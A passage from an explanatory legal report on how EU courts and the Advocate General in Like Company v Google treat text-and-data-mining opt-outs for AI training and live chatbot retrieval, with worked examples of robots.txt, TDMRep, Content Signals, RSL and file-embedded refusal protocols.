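Under the interpretation test, rightholders cannot be sure when they publish a notice whether it works, and the answer may depend on who does the copying. The detection test would avoid that problem, but it would require every small company that analyses web pages to have the terms of those pages read, a burden the German legislature wanted to spare them.

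### Who must prove what software could do

The Hamburg courts placed the burden of proving the reservation on the photographer, Kneschke. A company that relies on an exception normally has to show that its conditions are met, and LAION showed that it had copied a freely accessible picture for automated analysis. A valid reservation would have removed the exception. Because Kneschke relied on the reservation, he had to show that it had the required form.

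This is a heavy burden when the copying happened years ago. Kneschke would have needed evidence that software in 2021 could find the usage page, connect it with a picture stored elsewhere on the site, interpret the general ban as covering mining, and skip the picture. A company usually holds the best evidence of what its own tools could do. Kneschke named a tool, WebOpt-Out, that could recognise such refusals, but the Regional Court considered that he had referred only to services from 2023.

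The burden of proof should be lighter for copying done now. A claimant can give the terms page to several commercial language models and show the court that all of them recognise the ban. That would prove that software can interpret the ban, but not that a crawler could have found that page on the site. An opt-out in an established format avoids most of this dispute because crawlers already have software that acts on it. Freshfields advises rightholders to opt out expressly and in such a format, and gives robots.txt as an example.

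Kneschke could not have followed that advice on the agency's website. González Otero sees a similar difficulty for artists whose works circulate as separate files on platforms, by email or through file-sharing services. A strict test therefore benefits large publishers with technical staff.

### Whether language models make ordinary prose sufficient

No court has yet ruled on opt-outs written in prose in a case where the company doing the copying had its own advanced language models. The two Hamburg judgments would support the rightholder in such a case, because both allow the standard for machine readability to rise as technology improves, and in 2026 nobody can plausibly argue that software cannot understand a sentence such as "We reserve all rights to text and data mining."

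According to Keller, LAION argued on appeal that software must be able to find a restriction automatically, understand it and classify it correctly, without a risk of inaccuracy or misinterpretation, and that understanding one sentence is not enough. The agency's item 18 illustrates the risk of misinterpretation. Read literally, its ban on indexing also excludes search engines, which the agency may well have wanted to allow. A model would have to either apply the text as written or infer what the agency meant.

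González Otero objects to using language models to establish compliance. She argues that a model's interpretation is probabilistic, so nobody could verify whether a company had complied, and that case-by-case interpretation does not suit large-scale mining. She concludes that prose written for people is a weak basis for an automated block.

Her objection is strongest when a website's terms are vague, and less convincing when they expressly ban mining. A company can often use a model to interpret the terms once per website rather than once per picture, and keep a record of the text and the model's result. When the result is uncertain, the company can leave the site out. It then loses some material it could lawfully have used, but that is a smaller problem than infringing copyright.

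An explicit ban written in prose on an easily found page should therefore count as machine-readable when a company with capable language models copies the work today. This conclusion fits the German rulings better than the Danish one. Under the Danish Eastern High Court's test, prose would be enough only once scrapers typically used such models to check for refusals. The test also gives companies little reason to start checking, since a refusal they never learn to recognise remains ineffective.

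Websites use terms such as "AI use", "scraping" and "training" in different senses, and the directive defines only text and data mining, a practical difficulty that better models will not remove. Keller argues that reliable automated compliance needs a shared vocabulary, and that courts cannot supply one because they only judge particular facts after the event.

### Copying that the exception does not cover

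A reservation matters only where the TDM exception would otherwise permit the copying. In GEMA v OpenAI, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the exception does not cover some of what happens during training. GEMA, which manages music rights for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce.

The text and data mining exception covers the copies a company makes to assemble training material but not those made in training the model, according to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's official legal database. The Munich court reasoned that copying during training does more than prepare for mining. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court treated lyrics that remain in the finished model as ordinary copies because they serve no further analysis.

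On this view, a songwriter can object to a model memorising their lyrics without having made a reservation, because no exception permits that copying. The songwriter still needs a reservation to stop the company from collecting the lyrics for its training material.

The Munich ruling is hard to reconcile with the non-binding opinion in Like Company v Google. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the opinion treats training as normally within the text and data mining exception. If the Court of Justice follows the opinion, reservations will control more of the training process than under the Munich approach.

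In LG München I (2026), decided on 31 July, the same Munich court ordered the operator of an AI music generator to stop copying five musical works and the chorus of a sixth without the claimant's consent, including copying in the United States for training. German courts can apply foreign copyright law to copying abroad, so an order of this kind need not rest on EU law and does not show that an EU reservation applies to copying in the United States.

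### The pending appeals

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one description was not text and data mining, because mining involves large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of such mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*.

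Koch also said that the judges must refer open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A few days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, wrote that the German court was about to refer questions, including some on machine-readable opt-outs. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), on a German news site, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

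A referral would delay the ruling but could produce a definition that binds every member state. Without a referral, the judges might not decide what counts as machine-readable. LAION won on two independent grounds, so if the judges agree that the research exception applies, they can dismiss the appeal without addressing item 18.

Hogan Lovells lists a further appeal in the Danish case as pending, and GEMA v OpenAI is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. As of early December 2026, courts in other member states do not appear to have ruled on what form a reservation must take. A company that copies from websites across the EU therefore has appeal rulings from only two countries to guide it, and neither is final.

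| Case | Form of reservation | Date of copying | Test | Result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneschke v LAION, Hamburg Regional Court, 27 September 2024 | General ban on bots, in prose on the agency's usage page | Second half of 2021 | Interpretation, with prose probably sufficient if technology allowed (remarks in passing) | LAION won under the research exception; validity left open | Upheld on appeal, with different reasoning on the reservation |
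| DPG Media v HowardsHome, Amsterdam District Court, late 2024 | Publishers did not prove a suitable one | By 2024 | Automated systems can detect and process it in practice | HowardsHome could rely on the TDM exception | No appeal ruling known |
| BoligPortal v ReData, Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, 22 October 2025 | Express ban on mining, in prose in an HTML policy linked from the front page | By 2025 | Detection | Valid; preliminary injunction against ReData | Overturned |
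| Kneschke v LAION, Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 10 December 2025 | Same ban on the agency's usage page | Second half of 2021 | Interpretation, judged by the technology of 2021 | Not shown to be valid; LAION won under both exceptions | Before the Federal Court of Justice |
| BoligPortal v ReData, Danish Eastern High Court, 12 May 2026 | Same HTML policy | By 2025 | Interpretation by the processes typically used in scraping | Invalid; injunction lifted | Further appeal listed as pending |

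## The Advocate General's opinion on training and live answers

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the 2019 directive means in every member state. Its first case about generative AI is Like Company v Google, in which a Hungarian publisher objects to the way Google's Gemini chatbot uses news articles. Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026.

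An Advocate General independently proposes how the judges should decide a case. The proposal does not bind them, but the Court usually follows such opinions, according to AFP's *IA* (2026). AFP expects a judgment within about six months, but Cornelißen notes that the Court has not set a date. The Hungarian court that asked for guidance will then decide the dispute, and the Court's answers will bind both it and other national courts that face a similar problem.

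### A summary full of invented details

Like Company runs several web portals. One of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns its money from advertising, so it loses income when readers get the same news elsewhere. On 21 July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake.

An unknown user later asked Gemini for a Hungarian summary of the article. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt and that construction would harm the environment. None of this was in the original article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that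 size could hold 1,875 cubic metres.

Like Company claims that Google infringed its rights between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024 by training Gemini on its articles and by reusing them in answers. It relies on Article 15(1) of the 2019 directive rather than on copyright in the articles. Article 15(1) gives press publishers established in the EU a right related to copyright, which lets them control whether online services copy their publications or make them available. The right protects the publisher's investment in producing an article. Like copyright, it covers the way the article is written, and anyone may repeat the facts.

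### Why the judges may not answer the questions about training

Two of the Hungarian court's four questions concern training, and the Advocate General advises the Court of Justice of the European Union to reject both as hypothetical. According to the Court's press release, he reasons that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He adds that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the press publishers' right would not cover it anyway.

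If the Court accepts the point about online use, a publisher that holds only the press publishers' right cannot use it against training. It would need copyright, which may belong to the journalists. The point is open to question because Article 4(1), which Szpunar quotes, lists the press publishers' right among those the TDM exception limits. Lawmakers must have thought that some mining could infringe it. But they may have had in mind only mining that an online service does while serving its users, which would leave training outside the right.

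The European Copyright Society, a group of independent academics founded in 2012, noted in its comment on the Hungarian reference that the case is seen as a potential landmark. The record is a weak basis for a landmark ruling because it contains only an unsupported allegation about training and one example of a chatbot answer, much of which was invented.

### Why training would still fall within the exception

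Szpunar discusses training anyway, to assist the Court, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. He concludes that using works for training involves reproducing them, so a company needs permission or an exception. He bases his view that the text and data mining (TDM) exception normally covers training on the exception's wording, context and purpose.

Allowing training under the exception must also pass the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. The Advocate General considers all three conditions met.

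Scholars have criticised this position for opposing reasons. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a journal article, argues that the exception cannot cover generative uses because they fail the three-step test, partly because a model's output can replace the works it was trained on. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not store protected expression. On that view, a company would need the exception only as a fallback.

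The Advocate General's reasoning is probably weakest on how free training affects licensing. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that the Advocate General accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Both facts suggest a conflict with normal exploitation. The best answer is that rightholders who want to sell licences can opt out of free copying. That answer holds only if opt-outs work in practice, so the case for a broad exception depends heavily on them.

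### Which refusals he would accept

Cornelißen reports that a company training a model under the exception must have lawful access to the material and respect valid reservations. Because access must be lawful, the company may not collect material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection.

The Advocate General names robots.txt as a common means of making a reservation. He also expressly accepts Google-Extended, a name that site operators can use in robots.txt to refuse some of Google's AI uses. A reservation in a website's terms of use may also be enough, if current crawlers can reliably understand it. He considers uniform standards ideal and believes they are coming.

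The Advocate General's test for terms of use is stricter than the first Danish court's detection test. The test does not settle the disagreement between the Hamburg and Danish appeal courts, because "current crawlers" could mean the best crawlers a company could build today or the ones companies normally run. The word "reliably" favours robots.txt over prose on either reading.

The Advocate General points to the training-data summary required by the AI Act as a way for rightholders to find out whether a company has respected a reservation. The summary offers little help to a small site such as balatonkornyeke.hu, because providers have to name only the domains from which they took the most data.

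The Advocate General also considers whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU, but this question belongs to the part of the case he calls hypothetical. If the judges follow his advice, they will not decide it.

### Two ways a live answer can infringe

Advocate General Szpunar advises the Court to concentrate on Gemini's live retrieval of articles. He classifies this as an online use of a press publication, so the press publishers' right applies. He also concludes that the EU may regulate it without breaching the principle that such rights are territorial. A publisher therefore has a stronger case against live retrieval than against training in California.

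The publisher can establish unlawful copying by showing that the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, in particular by bypassing effective technical measures that restrict access or scraping. It can also do so by showing that the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

In its press release, the Court describes these as two factors on which infringement depends, which could mean that a publisher has to prove both. Cornelißen, Rijo and Schrepel all read them as alternatives. The difference matters when a chatbot gets past a paywall and reports only the facts it found there. If the factors are alternatives, the provider has infringed the publisher's right even though the facts are not protected.

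Whether an answer substitutes for an article depends on how much of the article's expression it keeps. A chatbot may state that Kozsó wants to bring dolphins to the lake, because that is a fact, but it may not follow the article's account so closely that reading the article becomes pointless. Rijo reports that rewording alone does not make an answer lawful. Bonadio takes a view more favourable to Google, arguing that short paraphrased summaries fall outside Article 15(1) because it does not cover very short extracts.

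Like Company's example seems to fail both tests. Its site had no paywall, and the answer was so full of invented details that it probably preserved little of the article's expression. Rijo reports that the Advocate General also doubts that the example is infringement. Like Company may therefore lose even if the Court adopts a rule that helps other publishers.

A single answer can be an unlawful copy of an article. But as a rule, the provider infringes the separate right to control making the article available to the public only if the article's expression appears systematically in answers to questions about it.

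### What precautions a provider must take

A chatbot's answers vary with each question, so its provider cannot check them all in advance. The Advocate General would hold the provider responsible if infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter such use credibly and effectively.

This resembles the standard the Court set for video platforms in its 2021 YouTube judgment, which was also based on what a reasonably diligent operator would do. The comparison is imperfect because YouTube's users choose what to upload, whereas a chatbot provider builds the system that writes the answers. A court could therefore reasonably expect more from the provider.

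The Advocate General does not say in the opinion which measures are appropriate. Cornelißen suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and comparing each answer with the original article. According to Schrepel, the Advocate General thinks Google appears to have taken appropriate measures.

These precautions would limit what a system does in use, but they do not depend on any notice from the publisher. A provider would also have to take them for articles on a completely open site.

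### Why an open website does not imply consent

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers. The Advocate General rejects this argument at point 227 of the opinion, which Schrepel quotes and summarises. The bots that scrape pages for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index pages for search engines, and Google uses the same bots for both. A publisher that blocks them may therefore damage its position in search results. It may leave its site open only to get visitors from Google Search, so an open site does not imply that the publisher also accepts chatbot summaries.

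A publisher that does not reserve its rights cannot object to lawful mining, including most training. It can still object to a live answer that replaces its article, because failing to reserve rights does not license that answer.

### Whether ignoring robots.txt counts as getting round a block

A chatbot can ignore a line in robots.txt and fetch the page anyway. Whether a simple notice could control live retrieval depends mainly on whether this counts as unlawful access.

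The best argument for publishers comes from point 227, which refers to "a protocol such as 'Robots.txt' or other measures designed to block those bots". The word "other" implies that robots.txt is itself such a measure. If so, a publisher can argue that a bot has got round a block when it ignores the file.

The context weakens that argument. In point 227, the Advocate General explains why leaving a site open does not amount to consent, but does not define unlawful access. In the press release, the Court of Justice describes the access test more narrowly, as getting round "effective technical measures", and gives a paywall as its example. The 2001 copyright directive uses a similar phrase for measures that control the use of a work, such as encryption. Robots.txt does not control access in that sense.

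The Advocate General's treatment of training also suggests that ignoring robots.txt does not in itself make access unlawful. As Cornelißen describes it, bypassing technical protection makes access unlawful, while robots.txt serves as a reservation of rights. That reservation would add very little if ignoring robots.txt already made access unlawful.

Ignoring a line in robots.txt is therefore probably not enough. A stronger measure would be a server that recognises a chatbot's bot and refuses to send it the page. If the bot then got the page by falsely identifying itself as an ordinary browser, it would be getting round a measure that had blocked it.

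Publishers can also argue from the TDM exception. Fetching an article to answer a question may involve temporary technical copies. If the provider needs the TDM exception for those copies, a valid reservation in robots.txt makes the exception unavailable. But the provider could try to rely instead on the older exemption for temporary copies, which has no reservation clause. The outcome would then depend on that exemption's conditions, such as whether the copies have economic significance of their own.

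The table applies the opinion to a publisher that holds both copyright and the press publishers' right. It assumes that EU law governs the copying and that the two ways of infringing are alternatives.

| What the publisher does | A company copies articles for training | A chatbot fetches an article and repeats only facts | A chatbot's answer replaces the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the site open | Normally lawful | Lawful | Can infringe |
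| Refuses in robots.txt, and the bot ignores it | Infringes, unless another exception applies | Probably lawful, but disputed | Can infringe |
| Uses an effective block, and the bot gets round it | Not covered by the TDM exception | Can infringe | Can infringe |

### How a technical refusal would govern a system in use

The middle column matters most for AI behaviour after training. A chatbot that repeats facts from an open page does not infringe the press publishers' right. If the publisher installs an effective block, the same answer can become unlawful because of how the chatbot obtained the page. The block would then determine what the system may do when a user asks a question.

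Such a refusal would also work faster than a training opt-out. A block on live retrieval takes effect the next time a bot visits, whereas opting out of training cannot remove a publisher's articles from models already trained. The block is also easier to test, because the publisher can record bots' visits in its server logs and question the chatbot about a newly published article. Bots that pose as ordinary browsers would still be hard to identify.

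The opinion directly concerns only press publishers and online services that use their articles. Cornelißen argues that the opinion's reasoning applies to any application that retrieves web content and builds answers from it. This is plausible for other websites whose text is protected by copyright, because the concept of reproduction in the press publishers' right comes from copyright. It is much less plausible for agents that act on websites, because they may copy nothing protected.

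The legal force would also come mostly from a technical barrier to bots. Any site can publish a robots.txt file cheaply, but effective blocking requires software that can tell bots from people even as bots change how they disguise themselves. This favours publishers that can pay for such software. If the Court adopts the narrow meaning of unlawful access, EU law will protect a publisher's refusal during live retrieval only once the publisher has found a way to enforce part of it technically.

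### Whether publishers can afford to refuse

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for Google. But according to AFP, a Google spokesperson welcomed the opinion's conclusion on training and pointed to the controls that let publishers object to the use of their content. The most serious criticism so far concerns the practical value of those controls.

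At point 235, the Advocate General writes that his approach leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers". He reasons that chatbots need press articles to answer news questions accurately. Publishers can withhold their articles by technical means and sue over answers that copy too much, so providers should have an incentive to pay.

Schrepel, who studies competition law, replies that bargaining power depends on what each side loses if it walks away. A publisher that blocks Google's shared bot may disappear from the search engine that brings it most of its readers. If one publisher refuses, Google can base its answer on another publisher's report. The Advocate General recognises what publishers lose by blocking when rejecting implied consent in point 227, but ignores it in point 235.

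Schrepel also questions the opinion's evidence. By his count, 18 of its 34 statements about the market cite no source. Five competition authorities, including the European Commission, have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, but the opinion cites none of them. It also doesn't mention the Commission's investigation into the same conduct, which opened eleven months before the opinion. He notes that unsourced statements aren't necessarily wrong and that several of these are standard, but he says no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain effectively.

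The objection is strongest against Google, because publishers can usually block a chatbot company without losing many readers if it has no major search engine. Google could reduce the problem by letting publishers refuse live answers while staying in search. Google-Extended offers a separate choice, but only for some AI products and uses.

Experts quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026) are more optimistic about licensing. They expect the need for fresh news to push chatbot companies into agreements with publishers. This seems likely for large publishers with exclusive reporting, because a chatbot cannot easily find the same information elsewhere. A small site that reports the same local news as its competitors has much less to sell. Even with a legally protected right to block Google, such a site may lose too much by using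 it.

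## How the competing protocols express a refusal

Refusing Google would be less risky for a small news site if the site could keep its articles out of chatbot answers and still appear in search results. The protocol, the agreed format for writing a refusal, determines whether the site can express that choice. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the media standards body behind the picture metadata described earlier, counts at least ten independent mechanisms for refusing AI training.

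The mechanisms use either location-based or work-based signals. A location-based signal covers everything at a particular web address, such as every picture in one folder of a website. A work-based signal applies to the work itself, so in principle it covers every copy, wherever it appears. Open Future (2024) considers location-based signals simpler and cheaper for people who run their own sites. Photographers who publish on other people's sites can directly use only work-based signals.

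### How a crawler reads robots.txt

Martijn Koster defined robots.txt, the oldest of these protocols, in 1994. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out its current rules. A file consists of groups, each of which names one or more crawlers in its user-agent lines and then lists the paths they may or may not fetch.

A crawler looks for a group of rules with its own name, ignoring capitalization. If there is none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if neither exists, no rules apply. Within a group, the rule with the longest path matching the page's address applies. If an "allow" and a "disallow" rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow "allow". It may fetch any page that no rule matches.

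```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: TrainBot
Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/

User-agent: SearchBot
Allow: /
```

Suppose TrainBot, SearchBot and NewBot visit this site. NewBot started work last week, and the site's operator has never heard of it.

| Page | TrainBot | SearchBot | NewBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| /photos/lake.jpg | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| /photos/press/portrait.jpg | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
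| /drafts/plan.html | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

TrainBot may not fetch the lake picture, because its address begins with /photos/. The portrait's address matches both of TrainBot's rules, but the "allow" rule has the longer path (14 characters against 8), so TrainBot may fetch it. TrainBot may also fetch the draft, which the operator probably did not intend. The ban on drafts is in the asterisk group, which a crawler with its own group ignores.

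NewBot has no group, so it follows the asterisk group and is allowed to take every photograph on the site. An operator who wants to refuse AI crawlers by name has to keep learning new names, which is why IPTC warns publishers that this seemingly simple method is one of the most difficult. The operator could instead refuse every crawler under the asterisk and allow chosen ones by name, but this would also shut out new search engines.

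A crawler may fetch everything if the server replies that it has no robots.txt file, but it must assume that the operator refuses everything if the server fails and returns an error. A crawler should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so a new refusal should take effect within about a day. The refusal does not affect pages the crawler has already collected.

### Permission to fetch and permission to use

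The robots.txt file lets SearchBot fetch the lake picture but doesn't specify what its operator may do with the copy. The company could index it for search, train a model on it, or show it to a chatbot. The crawler names in the example suggest a purpose, and the specification recommends that crawlers describe their purpose when they identify themselves. But a company can later use a stored copy for something else, and robots.txt has no rule about that.

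The robots.txt specification states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and advises operators who need to control access to use a real security measure such as a login. This supports the narrower reading of the Advocate General's opinion, under which a bot that ignores robots.txt has not bypassed an effective technical measure.

Google lets site operators refuse some uses of their pages through robots.txt without refusing its crawler. An operator can write a group for Google-Extended, which the Advocate General accepts as a reservation. No crawler has that name, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI* quotes Google's 2023 explanation that its existing crawlers fetch the pages. Google reads the name in robots.txt only to decide what it may do with them. According to Temso's *Google-Extended*, a refusal covers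 training future Gemini models and live retrieval for Gemini's apps and for Vertex AI, Google's developer platform. It does not affect a site's place in Google Search.

The single name covers both training and live retrieval, so a publisher cannot refuse one and allow the other. The publisher also cannot use its server logs to check whether a refusal is followed, because the same Google crawlers visit whether or not the file contains one.

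Google-Extended also does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Press Gazette reports that a publisher would have to block Google's search crawler to keep its content out of them. IPTC points to another method, the "nosnippet" instruction, which, according to Google's documentation, applies to AI Overviews. But the instruction also removes the ordinary excerpt that helps attract readers to a search result.

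### The TDM Reservation Protocol

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) was written for Article 4 of the 2019 directive and addresses mining directly. W3C TDMRep Community Group's *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (2024) defines a field called tdm-reservation, which has the value 1 if the rightholder reserves the right to mine and 0 if not. The group works under the web standards body W3C, but the protocol is not a W3C standard. An operator can put the field in a file called tdmrep.json at a fixed address on the site:

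```
[
  { "location": "/photos/press/", "tdm-reservation": 0 },
  { "location": "/photos/", "tdm-reservation": 1 }
]
```

Software applies the first rule that matches the address. In this example, anyone may mine the press pictures, while the photographer reserves the rest of the folder. If the operator swapped the two rules, the reservation would cover the press pictures too. In robots.txt, the order would make no difference.

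An optional field, tdm-policy, gives the address of a file with the rightholder's contact details and information about licences. A company that finds a refusal can then see whom to ask for permission.

The operator can also put the two fields in a web page or in an HTTP header, the technical information sent with each page or picture. The group prefers the header, which works for any type of file, because it is simple and the company Spawning has already built it into its software interface. Publishers can also put the fields inside EPUB e-books and PDF documents, so that each copy carries them. TDMRep is therefore work-based for books but location-based for photographs. However, programs that check PDF/A files, a type of PDF meant for archives, report the fields as errors.

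The W3C TDMRep Community Group kept the protocol separate from robots.txt so that opting out would not affect search indexing. But the tdm-reservation field applies to all mining, so a newspaper cannot use it to refuse AI training while allowing media monitoring. It would have to offer the monitoring company a licence instead. The field also has no separate setting for live chatbot answers, so it affects them only if the law treats fetching a page for a chatbot as mining.

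The W3C TDMRep Community Group (2025) lists major book and academic publishers, e-book distributors and newspapers as adopters of TDMRep. IPTC found a tdmrep.json file at only nine of the 504 news publishers it checked in November 2026, though that count leaves out publishers that use only the TDMRep header.

### Adding permitted uses to robots.txt

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for their owners, extended robots.txt instead. Allen's *Giving users choice with Cloudflare's new Content Signals Policy* introduced three signals. The first, "search", covers building a search index and showing links and short excerpts. The second, "ai-input", covers feeding a page into a model, for instance to answer a user's question, and the third, "ai-train", covers training.

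```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

With these lines, the operator lets every crawler fetch every page, allows search and refuses training. Because ai-input is missing, the operator has not used this file to grant or refuse permission for live answers.

In comments inside robots.txt, Cloudflare explains the signals and states that visitors accept them as a condition of access and that any restriction is an express reservation under Article 4. Crawlers ignore comments, as Allen acknowledges, so it is doubtful that a bot's operator has agreed to a contract by collecting the page. The reservation has a better legal basis than the contract claim. An ordinary program can act on "ai-train=no" once its developer knows the term, which is much easier than interpreting a page of legal prose. Under the Danish appeal court's test, a court might still ask whether scraping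 software typically recognises the term.

RFC 9309 allows crawlers to interpret extra lines in robots.txt but does not require it. A company that has promised under the Code of Practice to follow RFC 9309 could therefore keep that promise by obeying every "disallow" rule, even if it ignored the Content-Signal line.

Cloudflare announced that it would add the signals "search=yes, ai-train=no" to the robots.txt files it already managed for more than 3.8 million domains whose owners had chosen to refuse training. It left out ai-input because it did not want to guess its customers' preference. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* found a Content-Signal line at 21 of 502 news publishers. All 21 allow search and refuse training, and 17 give no value for ai-input. Dagbladet and *The Atlantic* refuse live answers, while Nederlands Dagblad and the Swedish broadcaster SVT allow them. The latter two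 could not have expressed their choice to allow live answers but refuse training with Google-Extended or tdm-reservation alone.

The vocabulary may already be growing. Lumar's *Content Signals*, documentation from a company that audits websites, lists a fourth key called "use".

Some publishers use other location-based notices. One is ai.txt, a separate file for AI permissions at the top level of a site. IPTC found it at three publishers, none of which also had tdmrep.json. Another file, trust.txt, can contain the line "datatrainingallowed=no". The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced the tags "noai" and "noimageai" in 2022, which site operators place in a page or send in an HTTP header. No standards body has adopted these tags.

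### Refusals with a price attached

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher state the terms on which it would agree. RSL Collective's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), whose editors include staff of Yahoo, Condé Nast and Ziff Davis, describes how a publisher adds a "License" line to robots.txt with the address of a licence file. The main part of such a file might look like this:

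```
<content url="/photos/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
    <payment type="crawl">
      <amount currency="USD">0.015</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

This licence lets a company use the pictures in live answers if it pays 1.5 US cents per crawl. The company may not train on them, because listing permitted uses prohibits all others. Ordinary search is also prohibited because it isn't listed, so a publisher who forgets to include it blocks search unintentionally.

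RSL has the most detailed vocabulary of the location-based protocols. It distinguishes search, AI indexing, live answers and training. Publishers can vary the terms by country or by type of user, such as schools or commercial companies. A licence can cover a whole site or a single section of a page, and publishers can also embed the licence in the metadata of books, pictures and recordings.

Software that follows RSL must find the licence before it fetches anything, and must treat the material as unlicensed if it cannot obtain a valid one. A company that has not adopted RSL has made no such commitment, so the specification includes optional technical controls. A licence server can issue a digital token to companies that accept the terms, and the publisher's server can turn away bots without one. A bot that tricked its way past that server would be much more likely to fail the Advocate General's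 access test than one that ignored a line of text.

RSL Collective's *The content rights standard for the Internet* lists Cloudflare, Creative Commons, Reddit and Yahoo as supporters, but none of the largest model developers. IPTC's *RSL — License* found the RSL License line at two of 502 news publishers, Bild and *The Guardian*. IPTC would prefer a formal IETF standard, but thinks RSL or Content Signals could still become the de facto solution if the IETF does not agree on one.

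### Refusals inside the file

Photographers can write a refusal into the picture file. IPTC worked with the PLUS Coalition, which maintains a vocabulary for picture licences, to add a Data Mining field to its metadata standard. Camera Bits' *Now in Photo Mechanic* lists options for the field, including "Allowed", "Prohibited", "Prohibited for AI/ML training" and "Prohibited for Generative AI/ML training". None of them is specific to live answers.

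A photographer can set the opt-out field in an image's metadata with the same software used for captions, without access to a web server. But anyone else can change it just as easily, and nothing in it proves who filled it in. IPTC found the field in pictures from 14 of 547 publishers.

Under C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, software attaches a digitally signed record of a file's origin and editing history. The creator can include a statement about mining and training in this record. Others can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it, but the signature does not prove that the signer owns the copyright.

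C2PA's original labels distinguished data mining, AI training, generative AI training and AI inference (using a work as input to a trained model). The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* reports that an assertion from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has replaced these labels. IPTC notes that creators can also use the CAWG assertion to permit training, so its presence alone is not an opt-out.

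### Refusals looked up from the work

A notice in a file's metadata is lost if someone removes the metadata. *TDM-AI*, by Posth and Richly, proposes storing the refusal outside the file and using the work itself to find it. Their protocol, TDM·AI, relies on the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which software calculates from the content of a text, picture or recording.

The photographer's software calculates the code for a picture. The photographer then signs a declaration refusing training and publishes it in a register under that code. An AI company that later obtains the picture calculates the code again and looks it up. STM's *Rights Reservation*, a guide from an association of academic publishers, explains that two parties with access to the content can derive the same or a similar code without exchanging information.

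The word "similar" matters because a smaller or cropped copy may produce a slightly different code. The company has to decide how close a match must be. A loose rule would exclude pictures that merely resemble the registered one, and a strict rule would miss some altered copies.

The company also needs the file to calculate the code, so it has already copied the picture when it discovers the refusal. The Hamburg Regional Court thought a crawler could check a page for a refusal while making only transient copies. That reasoning might cover a picture that the company checks quickly and then deletes, but not a collection that it stores first and checks months later.

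*TDM·AI*, a catalogue entry on the protocol, describes it as still emerging. A register is useful only if rightholders enter their works and companies consult it.

### The protocols compared

The adoption figures for news publishers come from IPTC's surveys in the autumn of 2026.

| Protocol | Attached to | Uses distinguished | Smallest unit | If someone copies the work elsewhere | Evidence of who made the declaration | Known adopters |
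|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Web address | None, only fetching by named crawlers | Single address | Lost | Control of the website | About half of news publishers refuse at least one AI crawler |
| Google-Extended, a name used in robots.txt | Web address | Gemini training and live retrieval, together | Single address | Lost | Control of the website | About 30% of news publishers |
| TDMRep | Web address; also the file for EPUB and PDF | Mining as a whole | Single page or file | Lost for photographs; survives in EPUB and PDF unless stripped | Control of the website or file; optional contact details | Book, academic and news publishers |
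| ai.txt | Web address | AI use | Site-wide file | Lost | Control of the website | 3 of 504 news publishers |
| Content Signals | Web address | Search, live answers, training | Site, by crawler | Lost | Control of the website | More than 3.8 million domains at launch |
| RSL | Web address or file | Search, AI indexing, live answers, training | Section of a web page | Lost, unless embedded in the file and not stripped | Publisher's own statement; optional cryptographic proof | Bild, *The Guardian* |
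| IPTC and PLUS field | File | Mining, AI training, generative AI training | Single picture | Survives unless stripped | None | 14 of 547 news publishers |
| C2PA assertion | File | Mining, two kinds of training, inference (original labels) | Single file | Survives unless stripped | Digital signature | Some C2PA data in 0.54% of news pictures |
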